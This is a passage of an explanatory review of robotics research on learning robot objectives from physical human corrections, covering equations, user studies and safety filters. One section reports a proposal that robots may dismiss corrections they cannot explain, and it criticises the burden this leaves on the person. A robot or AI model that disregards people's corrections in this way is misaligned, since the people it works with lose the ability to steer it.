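# The influence of Marcia O'Malley's research on physical corrections on reward learning and robot value alignment

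## The Rice and Berkeley experiments on learning from physical corrections, 2017 to 2018

A physical correction is a push, pull or twist that a person applies to a robot during a task to change what it is doing. In 2017 Marcia O'Malley, a professor of mechanical engineering at Rice University, and Dylan Losey, a doctoral student in her laboratory, worked with Andrea Bajcsy and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, on a method that uses these corrections as evidence of what the person wants. The method belongs to reward learning, which infers a machine's objective from human behavior or feedback instead of having a programmer write it. The method also addresses a small, concrete case of value alignment, the problem of getting machines to pursue what people want.

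The standard example is a coffee mug. A robot arm carries the mug from a cabinet down to a table, and a person sitting nearby notices that it is travelling too high: if it slipped, it would break. The person pushes the arm down. Most arms designed for contact with people run impedance control, under which the motors act like a spring and a damper attached to the planned path:

motor torque = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

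K sets the stiffness and B sets the damping. The arm gives way when the person pushes it, which keeps them safe, but the spring pulls it back up when they let go. Since the plan has not changed, the person has to hold the arm down all the way to the table. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that this approach is mistaken. People usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, and if its motion was the best one for its objective, then the objective was wrong too.

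### What Rice and Berkeley each brought

O'Malley directs Rice's Mechatronics and Haptic Interfaces Laboratory and works mainly on robots for training and rehabilitation, where a person and a machine often move the same joint at the same time. In *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2017) let a push change the robot's planned path as well as its current position. Their algorithm measures the force, assumes the person will keep pushing just as hard for a short while, and bends the next stretch of the path in the direction of the push. It chooses the bend that best balances compliance with the person's force against jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because human reaching movements keep jerk low. The bent stretch must also match the old path's position and velocity at both ends, so that the person never feels a sudden jump in force.

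Ten people tried this on the OpenWrist, a wrist exoskeleton for rehabilitation, by moving a cursor around a circle on a screen. The robot could follow the circle by itself, but only the person could steer around the two obstacles on it. With impedance control alone, participants applied an average torque of 4.64 newton-metres and pushed for 58% of the time. With deformation added, these figures fell to 2.25 newton-metres and 21%, and the movements became smoother. Collisions and tracking error both rose somewhat, though neither increase was statistically significant. Losey and O'Malley concluded that accuracy had not noticeably suffered, which slightly overstates the evidence, given only ten subjects and a p-value of 0.073 for the tracking error.

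However, a robot that only deforms its path does not learn from the push. In the OpenWrist experiment, each push could alter only the next 1.25 seconds of the path, after which the robot returned to its original circle. This works for avoiding an obstacle, but the person with the mug would have to keep pushing. At the end of their paper, Losey and O'Malley proposed learning the person's "energy function", the score by which that person ranks paths, and replanning to suit it. By the time the paper appeared, Losey had already been working on this at Berkeley, as a visiting scholar in Dragan's laboratory from May to August 2017, according to *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Nash's (2018) notes to a podcast interview with Losey and Bajcsy.

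Dragan's side contributed the expertise in inferring objectives. In 2013 she had published work on robots that infer a person's intended goal position from how the person steers them. The four authors now also wanted to infer how the person would like the robot to get there.

Credit for the formula that bends the path is not entirely clear. Bajcsy and colleagues cited an earlier paper by Dragan and others on the geometry of robot trajectories, and did not cite the Rice algorithm. In their 2018 Robohub article for general readers, *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction*, they credited Losey and O'Malley. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the journal article that combined the results, cited both the Dragan paper and the Rice algorithm. Each laboratory probably already had a version of the idea. Bajcsy and Losey contributed equally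 to the 2017 paper.

O'Malley's public remarks were about touch and bodily safety. In *Gentle nudges teach robots to better assist us*, an article by Williams from Rice's press office, O'Malley compared such robots with the voice assistant in her kitchen. Since she already talks to one machine, she saw no reason not to work physically with others. She added, "A lot of our work is about making human-robot interactions safe." In the same article, Losey instead emphasized that people push a robot for a reason and that the robot should learn from what they are trying to tell it.

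### How a push changes the weights

The robot's objective, or reward function, is the score it tries to maximize. Here it is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable aspect of the motion, such as the height of a cup above the table, and its weight is a number for how much that aspect matters to the person. With θ (theta) for the list of weights, the reward at each moment is

reward = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

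where φ lists the current feature values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and u is the force the person applies. The second term is a penalty for human effort, so a robot that needs someone to hold it down scores badly. The person knows θ. The robot does not, and has to estimate it.

To get from a push to θ, the robot needs some assumption about why people push. The authors took the noisily rational model, in which people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability but sometimes err:

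P(push given θ) ∝ exp(Q(push, θ))

Q is the total reward if the person pushes this way now and the robot behaves perfectly afterwards. A downward push is more likely if θ puts a high weight on closeness to the table, so a robot that senses one has reason to raise its estimate of that weight. Treating pushes as disturbances assumes instead that every push is equally likely whatever the person wants, which would mean the robot can learn nothing about θ from them.

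In principle, this determines the robot's best response to any push. The problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for acting when part of the situation is hidden, which here is θ. If the person also plans around what the robot is learning, it becomes an assistance game, in which human and robot share an objective that only the human knows. In practice, nobody could solve the problem fast enough. A seven-joint arm has fourteen continuous variables for its positions and velocities, and the weights add more. Computing Q for a single candidate θ is already a planning problem. Losey and colleagues pointed out that recent solvers could not find an exact solution within one second even for a toy problem with four state variables, while a robot being pushed has to react in milliseconds to seconds.

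The researchers therefore simplified the problem. For planning, they assumed that θ would become known at the next instant, so the robot had no reason to probe the person for information. They kept one best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every possible value (Losey's later work tracks that uncertainty). They also compared whole paths instead of single actions, so the robot did not need to compute Q.

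What remains is a loop. The robot plans the best path for its current estimate of θ and follows it under impedance control. When the person pushes, the robot works out an intended trajectory, the whole path it supposes the person wanted when they pushed at one point:

intended path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

U holds the person's force at the moment of contact and zeros at every other moment, μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A ties each point on the path to its neighbors. Without that tie only the touched point would move, and the intended path would have a spike in it that no one could have wanted. With it, the push spreads smoothly along the path. The robot then adds up each feature along both paths, written Φ, and shifts its weights by the difference:

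θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(intended) − Φ(planned))

If the intended path runs closer to the table than the planned one, the weight on closeness to the table goes up. The number α sets the size of the change. The robot then replans with the new weights, and the loop repeats. It replans from the start of the task rather than from the arm's current position, because if the plan always passed through that position, the person would feel no resistance. That resistance is how the person can tell what the robot still plans to do.

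The update follows from the noisily rational model in a few lines. For whole paths, the model makes an intended path more probable the higher its reward and the less it departs from the plan. Getting an exact probability would require a sum over every possible path, so the authors approximated that sum near the planned path. They also assumed that θ probably lies near the robot's starting estimate, with α setting how near. After a first push, the most probable θ is then the one that maximizes

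θ · (Φ(intended) − Φ(planned)) − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α

and setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. Later pushes each add a term of the same kind.

Two earlier methods in robotics used almost the same rule. In coactive learning, which Ashesh Jain and colleagues had applied to robot arms, a user improves one point of a proposed path and the robot moves its weights toward the improved version. Maximum margin planning, which Nathan Ratliff and colleagues published in 2006, compares the robot's path with a full demonstration. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged both methods and claimed as their own contribution the derivation from a model of physical interaction. Their robot also changes course in the middle of the task, whereas the earlier robots improved on their next attempt.

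The researchers simulated a point robot moving in a plane to test how much performance their approximations lost and how much inference added to the Rice deformation method. They compared the fast method with a fuller solution, which they could compute only by allowing θ just two values. When the simulated person followed the noisily rational model, the fast method did slightly worse, with a normalized regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) of 0.62 against 0.55. In another simulation, the person wanted the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop. With deformation alone, each push bent the path locally, and the bends slowly added up. With learning, the robot replanned the whole path and went around the laptop unaided after four corrections, so the person made fewer corrections and used less effort. This is the only direct comparison of the two methods in the joint work, and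 it had no human subjects.

### Corrections that change too much

A seven-jointed arm is awkward to push. Someone who presses it toward the table may also tip the cup, and the update rule counts the tipping as deliberate. Take an invented example with two features, closeness to the table and cup tilt. Both weights start at 0 and α is 0.5. The person pushes down, and the intended path gains 0.4 in closeness and, by accident, 0.1 in tilt. The rule gives

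θ_new = (0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0.1) = (0.2, 0.05)

The second weight is now positive, so the robot has wrongly learned that the person prefers the cup tilted. It will plan paths that tilt the cup, and the person will have to correct it again.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, proposed that the robot assume each push is meant to change a single feature. Ideally the robot would calculate how changing each weight would shift the best path, and pick the weight whose shift looks most like the push. That calculation is too slow to do during contact, so the robot updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the example the new weights are (0.2, 0), so the robot learns nothing from the accidental tilt. The person can still correct a different feature with the next push. But the shortcut works only if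 the accidental change is smaller than the intended one. If the push instead changed tilt by 0.4 and closeness by 0.1, the robot would learn (0, 0.2), keeping the accidental change and ignoring the intended correction.

In a simulation, a simulated person wanted the cup lower but also tended to drag it toward their own body. Over 100 runs, this person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. The two rules performed identically when the simulated person made no errors. The experimenters had built in exactly the kind of error that updating one weight at a time is meant to filter out, so the simulation showed that the filter works but did not measure how often real people make that error.

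### The two user studies

Both user studies used a Kinova JACO2, an arm with seven joints. In the first, ten members of the Berkeley community compared the learning robot with one that used impedance control and did not learn. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup, and a fault in its objective made it let the cup tilt, carry it too high above the table, or pass it over a laptop. After a practice task, participants did each task twice with each robot and tried to correct the motion with as little pushing as possible.

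Learning reduced both the force people applied and the time they spent in contact with the arm, and it brought the robot's motion closer to the one the experimenters had specified (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point survey, the learning robot scored 5.10 for understanding what the participant wanted, against 1.70 for impedance control, and it also scored far better on effort and collaboration. Participants did not find it more predictable. They rated the robot's ease of anticipation at 4.70 with learning and 4.90 without, a difference well within chance, and one remarked that after a hard enough push the arm "would seem to fall into another mode". The gain in effort is convincing, but impedance control was easy to improve on because it could not learn at all. Each task also had only one weight for the robot to learn, so a push could hardly teach it the wrong thing.

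The second study took up that harder case. Twelve people used both update rules on two tasks. In one task only the weight for distance to the table was wrong, and in the other the weight for the cup's angle was wrong too. When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time gave a final estimate significantly closer to the true objective. When only the table weight was wrong, the results were mixed. The one-at-a-time rule better preserved the cup's angle, which had been right from the start, but left the distance to the table further from its target. Losey and colleagues suggested that the rule becomes more useful as the teaching gets more complicated. A plausible reason for the poor table result is that, as in the swapped example, some pushes tipped the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot ignored the change in height that the person intended.

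In both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule produced fewer updates in the wrong direction. Participants also thought it was better at learning what they meant and said it gave them less to undo, though they knew which rule the robot was running, which may have influenced their answers. The study found no significant difference between the rules in the force participants used or the time they spent pushing, and no overall difference in the quality of the robot's motion.

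In both studies, the experimenters chose every objective and showed participants the desired path before they began, so that there would be a true θ to measure against. The results therefore show how well people can communicate a known goal by pushing the robot, not whether the robot can discover what a person privately wants. Of the 22 participants, 21 had technical backgrounds.

The authors acknowledged several limits. The method cannot learn preferences about timing, such as wanting the robot to slow down near a person, because a push changes the shape of the robot's path but not its timing. They did not know when weights learned in one task should carry over to another. They had also chosen the features by hand, two or three per task, all easy for a person to see and correct by pushing. A household robot would need many more, and some would surely be missing. If a person pushes for a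 reason that none of the features captures, the robot still changes the weights of the features it has, a problem Bajcsy worked on next.

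## Andrea Bajcsy's work on misread corrections and robot safety, 2018 to 2026

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), by Berkeley doctoral student Andreea Bobu with Bajcsy, Jaime Fisac and Dragan, uses an example to introduce misspecification, the case in which no objective the robot can represent matches what the person wants. A robot arm carries a cup too close to someone's body, and they push the arm away. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people. The push also lowers the arm a little, so the 2017 update rule raises the weight on closeness to the table. The robot then travels lower, which the person didn't want, and still passes too close to them.

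Updating one weight at a time does not solve the problem, because the robot still picks from the features it has. Keeping a probability for every possible θ does not solve it either, because the probabilities have to add up to one, so some objective can become more probable even when all of them are wrong. A longer list of features would help, but the authors argued that any model will miss some of people's reasons for acting.

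### Estimating whether any known objective explains a push

Their remedy adds a number, β (beta), to the noisily rational model:

P(push given θ, β) ∝ exp(β × (θ · Φ(intended) − λ‖u‖²))

As before, Φ(intended) adds up the features along the intended path, and λ‖u‖² penalizes the person's effort. If β is 0, every push is equally likely whatever the person wants. As β grows, pushes close to the best one become more likely. Researchers usually fix β in advance and treat it as a measure of the person's rationality. Bobu and colleagues estimated it from each push and treated it as the robot's confidence in its own features. If a push looks irrational under every θ, the problem is probably in the features. They took this interpretation of β from *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, in which Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a drone estimate how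 well it could predict a pedestrian's motion.

Estimating θ and β together takes too long while someone is pushing, so the robot starts with β. It computes u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same values of the known features, and compares it with the actual push u:

estimated β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. The reasoning is that a person who wanted only the change the robot can see would not have spent effort on anything else.

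In an invented example, the robot's only feature is height, a push has a downward part and a sideways part (so k = 2), and λ is 1. If someone pushes 3 units down and 0.5 sideways, the smallest push with the same effect on height is 3 units straight down. The squared efforts differ by 0.25, so β is 4. If the person instead pushes 0.5 down and 3 sideways, most of the effort goes into sideways motion, for which the robot has no feature. The difference is then 9, and β is about 0.11.

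The robot then has to turn β into a decision about how much to learn. The researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, and fitted one distribution of β to the pushes that the robot's features could explain and another to those they could not. From these the robot calculates how probable it is that a new push is explained, and scales the 2017 update accordingly:

θ_new = θ_old + α × w × (Φ(intended) − Φ(planned))

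The factor w lies between 0 and 1. It depends on both θ_new and β, so the robot must solve for it numerically. If the robot is certain that its features explain the push, w is 1 and the rule is the same as in 2017, while certainty that they do not makes w 0 and leaves the weights unchanged.

### What the experiments found

Twelve people pushed a moving JACO arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of its cup. The arm did not learn during the test. Afterwards the researchers ran the estimator on the recordings with different sets of known features, so the same push could count as explained in one run and unexplained in another. β was significantly higher when the set included the relevant feature (p = 0.0017) and close to 0 when it did not. The unexplained pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so the 2017 rule would have learned incorrectly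 from them. β varied widely among explained pushes because some people pushed more efficiently than others, so a clumsy push may look like an unexplained one.

In the user study, twelve participants corrected a learning robot in four tasks. The arm carried the cup too high in two of them and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants tried both update rules in random order, without knowing how either worked. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β followed the experimenters' specified motion more closely (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, the two rules did not differ significantly on either measure.

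Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but they did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because a robot with no feature for the cup's angle cannot learn to hold the cup upright and can only avoid making other parts of its behavior worse.

The journal version, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), extended the method to full demonstrations and showed some of its failures. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked participants to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they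 asked participants to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, confidence was low for every set of weights.

With a different starting position, however, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from these paths, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. The robot could also be too uncertain. When asked to keep the cup near the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the model predicted that they would lower it immediately. A single gradual demonstration left the robot unsure about a feature it already had, and it needed several to settle on the right weights.

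The false confidence is the more serious problem, and it gets worse with richer models. If a robot can represent many objectives, one of them will nearly always fit a single push. Bobu and colleagues acknowledged that the robot would then need a large and varied set of inputs to detect that something was missing. Their method also cannot distinguish wrong features from a noisily rational model that poorly describes how people push.

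### When the robot does not understand a person who is right

A robot that learns less from pushes it cannot explain may ignore someone who has a good reason for pushing. For example, a robot with no feature for faces will treat a push as noise even when someone is pushing its arm away from their face. Bobu and colleagues suggested that it may be appropriate for a robot that assists people at close quarters to "simply dismiss human corrections that it cannot explain" and carry on with the task.

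Dismissing the push affects only what the robot learns. The arm still runs impedance control, so it gives way when the person pushes. This only partly answers the objection, because if the robot learns nothing, the person has to keep holding the arm away, which is the burden the 2017 method was meant to remove. Learning from the push under the old rule would not have helped either, since the robot would have changed its height above the table and stayed near the face.

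For tasks that people and robots do together, Bobu and colleagues proposed a better response, in which the robot stops and asks for clarification if confidence is low for every θ. Their user study tested only the reduced learning, using tasks where a cup was at the wrong height or angle and ignoring a push had no serious consequences.

### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) enabled the robot to ask a person to teach it a missing feature. Bajcsy was not an author of the paper, which appeared at a conference in 2021, but the method builds directly on her work. It uses β to detect that a feature is missing, and the 2017 update, one weight at a time, to learn how much the new feature matters.

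When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. To give one, the person guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, they start with the arm above the laptop and move it outward until they are comfortable with the distance. A neural network then learns a feature value φ between 0 and 1 for each state s of the robot and its surroundings. It assumes that the value falls along each trace, with some allowance for human error:

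P(s ranks above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Every pair of points on a trace provides a comparison, so a trace of 39 points, the average length in one experiment, provides 741. The training also encourages all traces to share a starting value and an ending value. The robot adds the finished feature with a weight of 0, then updates that weight using the push it could not explain earlier.

The researchers used traces from an expert on a real arm to compare their method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the whole reward from demonstrations. Their method came closer to the true reward in all three tasks, regardless of the amount of data. One likely reason is that traces include bad states that a good demonstration avoids, such as a cup directly over a laptop.

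The researchers ran the user study in a simulator because of the pandemic. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, taught three features with ten traces each. Their features were much better than random ones and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. The researchers told participants which feature to teach, whereas someone who pushes a robot at home would first have to work out what was bothering them. Bobu and colleagues noted that something as abstract as comfort might be hard to teach this way.

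The longer version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers robots that learn before they start work. People teach these robots each feature separately, then demonstrate how to combine the features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies feature traces as purely supplementary, because a trace teaches the robot what a feature is, but other feedback must show how much that feature matters.

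Feature traces can be ambiguous in the same way as pushes. Dragging an arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the table's edge and change its posture, and the person may have intended any of these effects. Ngui, McBeth and Amato's *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposed moving the laptop instead. Their system, FERRET, replays the same robot motion while a person edits a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the robot's motion has not changed, only the object that moved can explain the improvement.

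They tested this with a cup standing next to the laptop. From traces that moved the robot, all of their models marked the area around both objects as bad, and none learned that the laptop was what mattered. From traces that moved the laptop, one model learned a feature close to the true one. Two others, which used graph neural networks, marked too wide an area, and the 2021 method failed.

The successful model, called Relational, relies on manually designed inputs, including each object's type and its position relative to the robot's hand. Moving a laptop also changes its distance from the cup and from the edge of the table, so an edit identifies the object but not which of its relations the person cares about. This ambiguity doesn't arise in Relational because the only relations it includes are those between objects and the robot's hand. Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves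 and left a user study to future work, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would make such clean edits.

### Safety research at Carnegie Mellon

Bajcsy now leads the Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. The lab's publication list contains much more on safety and prediction than on physical corrections. StROL (2024), written with Losey, is the clearest continuation of the 2017 method. Much of the safety work comes from reachability analysis, a separate tradition in control theory for calculating which states a system can reach and when it can no longer avoid failure.

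Bajcsy was already combining reachability with models of human behavior at Berkeley, in the drone project that supplied β. The drone predicts where a pedestrian will walk. When the person departs from its predictions, β falls, the predictions spread out and the drone leaves more room. Reachability analysis is used to calculate a limit on how far the drone can stray from its planned path. Fisac and colleagues tested the method by flying a simulated drone among pedestrians replayed from recordings of 48 walks by 16 people. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the drone that updated β generally kept farther away from them than drones with a fixed high or low β, and it also arrived sooner. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. Because the pedestrians were recorded, the test could not show how people would react to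 the drone.

This project also addresses imperfect human models, as the corrections work does, but uses a different method. Other researchers have since made the predictions faster. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) noted that slow prediction had limited earlier robots to moving slowly among at most two people. Their version runs on a graphics processor at 125 updates per second and can track several people.

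#### A filter that predicts spills

A safety filter is a monitor that overrides a robot's planned action when it predicts an unavoidable failure. Traditional filters mostly prevent collisions, which engineers can describe with distances and equations of motion. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to write down, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. If a robot jerks the bottom of the bag upward, a spill becomes certain before any sweets fall out, so the filter has to act while the spill can still be prevented.

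Reachability analysis finds that moment with a value V for each state s:

V(s) = the smaller of ℓ(s) and the highest V(next state) that any action can achieve

Here ℓ(s) is negative if the failure has already happened. V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it does everything it can to stay safe, so if V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable.

The calculation requires predicting the next state, but nobody has good equations for how sweets move in a soft bag. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into an internal representation and predicts how each action will change it. They trained it on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. They also labeled which images showed a failure and used those labels to train a classifier that supplies ℓ. Reinforcement learning then approximated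 V inside the world model, so the robot could learn it without any more real spills. During use, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If V would fall to or below a set threshold, the filter substitutes the action it estimates to be safest.

For the main hardware test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad controller. They demonstrated lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so nothing could fall out, then had the controller lift open bags. It spilled sweets in 73.4% of 15 runs on its own and in 26.4%, or four runs, with the filter. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. A well-trained controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. In a separate demonstration, the filter overrode a person who was steering the arm remotely and tried to pull the bag up sharply.

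Nakamura and colleagues had trained the filter only on red Skittles bags. It still worked with bags of other colors and with a black tablecloth, but failed to prevent spills from Classic and Peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. They suspected that the world model recognized the new bags as similar objects but could not predict how they would move. The filter can protect only against failures it can predict, so it needs some examples of failures. Reachability analysis can give guarantees when the system's equations are known, but this version has none because its learned parts have errors.

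The filter comes from reachability analysis and does not use the corrections method. It checks a person's command and may reject it, whereas the corrections work treats a person's push as evidence about what the robot should do.

#### Later projects

*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024; presented in 2025) describes a system that lets a person add a safety constraint in words while the robot is working, such as staying out of an area behind caution tape. A vision-language model identifies what the words refer to in the robot's camera view, and the system updates a reachability controller to match. As with a physical correction, a person changes the robot's behavior during the task, but the method builds on reachability analysis and changes what the robot must avoid rather than the weights in its objective.

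The CMU Intent Lab lists two 2026 papers that extend these interests. "Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data", by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, is about reward learning, like the corrections work, but it concerns the data used to train reward models rather than what a robot should infer from a push. The point in its title also applies to the spill filter, which needed recordings of spills, and to feature traces, which start in bad states. "From Refusal to Recovery: A Control-Theoretic Approach to Generative AI Guardrails", by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Fisac and Bajcsy, applies control theory to generative AI. It belongs with the safety filters, which block a dangerous action and choose a safer one.

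## Dylan Losey's later work on corrections, from Rice to Virginia Tech

The 2017 robot kept a single best estimate of the weights θ and did not track how uncertain that estimate was. If a person pushes a cup of coffee away from a laptop, and the push also happens to move it away from a nearby table, the robot learns to avoid both, though the person may be happy for the coffee to cross the table. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) argued that the robot should be confident about avoiding the laptop but unsure about avoiding the table.

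### Tracking doubt about the weights

They used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is θ, and the measurement is the feature totals Φ along the path after the person has corrected it:

θ_new = θ_old + K(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

This is the 2017 rule with a matrix K, the Kalman gain, in place of the fixed number α. For a single weight that stays constant over time, the gain and the uncertainty P are

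K = PH / (H²P + N)

P_new = (1 − KH)P

N is the amount of noise in people's corrections, and H measures how much the best path's features would change if the weight changed. In an invented example, H is 1 and N is 0.25. If the robot is very unsure of a weight, with P = 1, then K is 0.8 and the correction reduces P to 0.2. If it is confident, with P = 0.01, then K is about 0.04, so the same correction moves the weight only a twentieth as far. If the laptop is far from the robot's path, H is 0 and the correction doesn't change the laptop's weight.

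Because the formula for P does not contain the correction itself, the robot can calculate in advance how much a given setting would reduce its uncertainty, and choose a starting position or virtual scene that leaves it least uncertain. Once the person has stopped correcting it, the robot can also plan cautiously. It finds the best path for its estimate of θ and for versions one standard deviation to either side, then adopts the version whose best path scores lowest. Losey and O'Malley chose this order of calculation because it is faster than searching for the path with the best worst-case score, but the resulting path can still do badly under one of the other versions.

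They tested the learning only in simulation, with 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the robot's starting position. The simulated person moved one point of each path, the one furthest from where it should be, which broke the filter's assumption about noise. The filter still learned faster than the rule with a fixed α. Letting the robot choose the arrangement helped most when it already had a good estimate of one weight and a poor estimate of the other.

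Tracking uncertainty required a stronger assumption about people. In coactive learning, a correction only has to improve the path, whereas the filter treats the corrected path as the person's ideal path plus random error. The robot also has to calculate how its best path changes with each weight, and in these simulations it learned only between attempts at the task.

In *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) conceded that the 2017 method was practical only for simple tasks with a few features, because replanning a more complex path takes longer than a second. In their alternative, a designer decides beforehand how θ shapes the path, for instance as a list of waypoints or a goal position. A push then changes θ, and with it the rest of the path, in under a millisecond and without a planner. The method assumes that people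 push in proportion to the robot's errors in position and velocity, so it can also deal with bad timing, which the 2017 method could not. They proved that the learning rule is stable. But when the designer had described the path in the wrong terms, methods that did not learn eventually performed better.

The *Publications* list of Losey's current laboratory at Virginia Tech includes one more 2019 paper with O'Malley on how people teach robots, "Enabling robots to infer how end-users teach and learn through human-robot interaction". Their only joint entry after 2019 is the 2021 journal article on the original experiments.

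### Pushes that make sense only together

Losey moved from Rice to Stanford, where he worked with the computer scientist Dorsa Sadigh, and then to Virginia Tech. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), he and Sadigh's group questioned the assumption that each push is separate evidence about θ.

In their example, two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries toward the wrong spot on a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm toward the right spot squeezes the bag, and pushing the second arm the same way restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation concludes that the person does not mind a squeezed bag. The robot could instead wait until the end and learn from the final path, but then it could not improve during the task. The final path may also be poor, with the bag held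 properly in some stretches and too close to an obstacle in others.

Li and colleagues scored the sequence as a whole. Each push bends the path left by the previous one, using the 2017 bending formula. After n pushes, the score for a candidate θ is

D(θ) = Σ dⁿ⁻ⁱ × θ · Φ(path after push i) − γ × Σ‖push i‖²

The first sum rewards good paths at every stage, with d reducing the influence of earlier ones. The second sum penalizes effort, so an objective becomes less plausible if it makes some of the pushes unnecessary. The noisily rational model then gives

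P(pushes given θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ))

where D*(θ) is the highest score that any n pushes could have achieved under θ. This comparison is what rescues the first push on the bag. Someone who cares about the bag's shape still has to squeeze it briefly, so the best available sequence under that objective includes a squeeze too, and the person loses little by comparison.

Finding D* means searching over both when to push and how hard, which is too slow to do during contact. The researchers computed D* beforehand for a list of candidate objectives, by sampling random moments for the pushes and then optimizing the forces. The robot then only has to calculate D while someone is pushing it, but it can recognize only objectives on the list, and the stored values apply only to the path it started with.

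Fifteen people tried the method online, steering simulated robots with arrow keys. With one robot, learning from the final path was about as accurate as learning from the sequence of corrections, but the final path was much less informative when two robots had to keep formation.

Nine people then pushed two real Franka arms carrying a grocery bag, in five episodes each. The robot had to identify the right objective from three candidates. It succeeded in 82% of episodes when it considered the sequence of pushes, 53% when it used the final path and 31% when it treated pushes independently, which was no better than the roughly 33% expected from guessing. This is strong evidence against the independence assumption for tasks where fixing one fault creates another. However, the researchers had designed the task to have that property and told participants which objective to teach.

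### Learning without a list of features

The sequence method still relied on hand-written features. At Virginia Tech, Mehta and Losey replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that scores each state of the robot and its surroundings (*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2023). A path's reward is the total of those scores. Because there is no list of features to choose from, the method needs another way to interpret a person's input.

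Mehta and Losey's method compares each input with nearby alternatives. If a person guided the arm along one path, they presumably preferred it to slightly different ones. The method generates these alternatives by smoothly bending the path, much as in 2017, but with random noise in place of the person's force. It then trains the network to give the preferred path a higher reward, using the same comparison formula as feature traces but with the rewards of two paths in place of two feature values.

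A demonstration of the whole task should receive a higher reward than deformed copies of it. A correction covers only part of the motion, and should receive a higher reward than both the part it replaced and deformed copies of the correction. People can also rank motions that the robot has performed. The training uses only the comparison the person made, since the better of two attempts may still be bad. It adds up the errors from all three kinds of feedback, so people can combine them as they like.

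The robot trains three such networks on the same data and averages their scores. When the networks rank two motions differently, the robot can show both to the person and ask which is better. An optimizer uses the average score to plan a path, so the robot avoids the trial and error of reinforcement learning next to a person.

In a simulation, every version of the method received six inputs. The version that received two of each of the three kinds worked better than versions that received only one or two kinds. The next best versions used corrections alone or corrections with demonstrations. Mehta and Losey attributed this to timing, because the robot updated its reward between corrections, whereas the simulated person gave all the demonstrations at once.

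Their user study had 15 participants, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup near the table, keeping away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each participant taught the robot with the unified method and with three others that also lacked hand-written features, giving six inputs each time. The unified method had significantly lower regret than two of the others on every task. It beat the third, behavior cloning, which copies people's actions directly, only on the task of keeping away from the person. Participants judged the unified method the best learner, but they did not find it significantly easier to teach. The study gives little evidence of how much the corrections contributed, because each group had only five people and no condition used corrections alone.

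Another experiment measured what the robot loses by learning without features. It compared this approach with coactive learning, which resembles the 2017 rule, and with the feature-trace method. Ten simulated people taught a real UR10 arm three tasks, with 20 inputs per task.

| What the robot knew | Regret of the unified method after 20 inputs |
|---|---|
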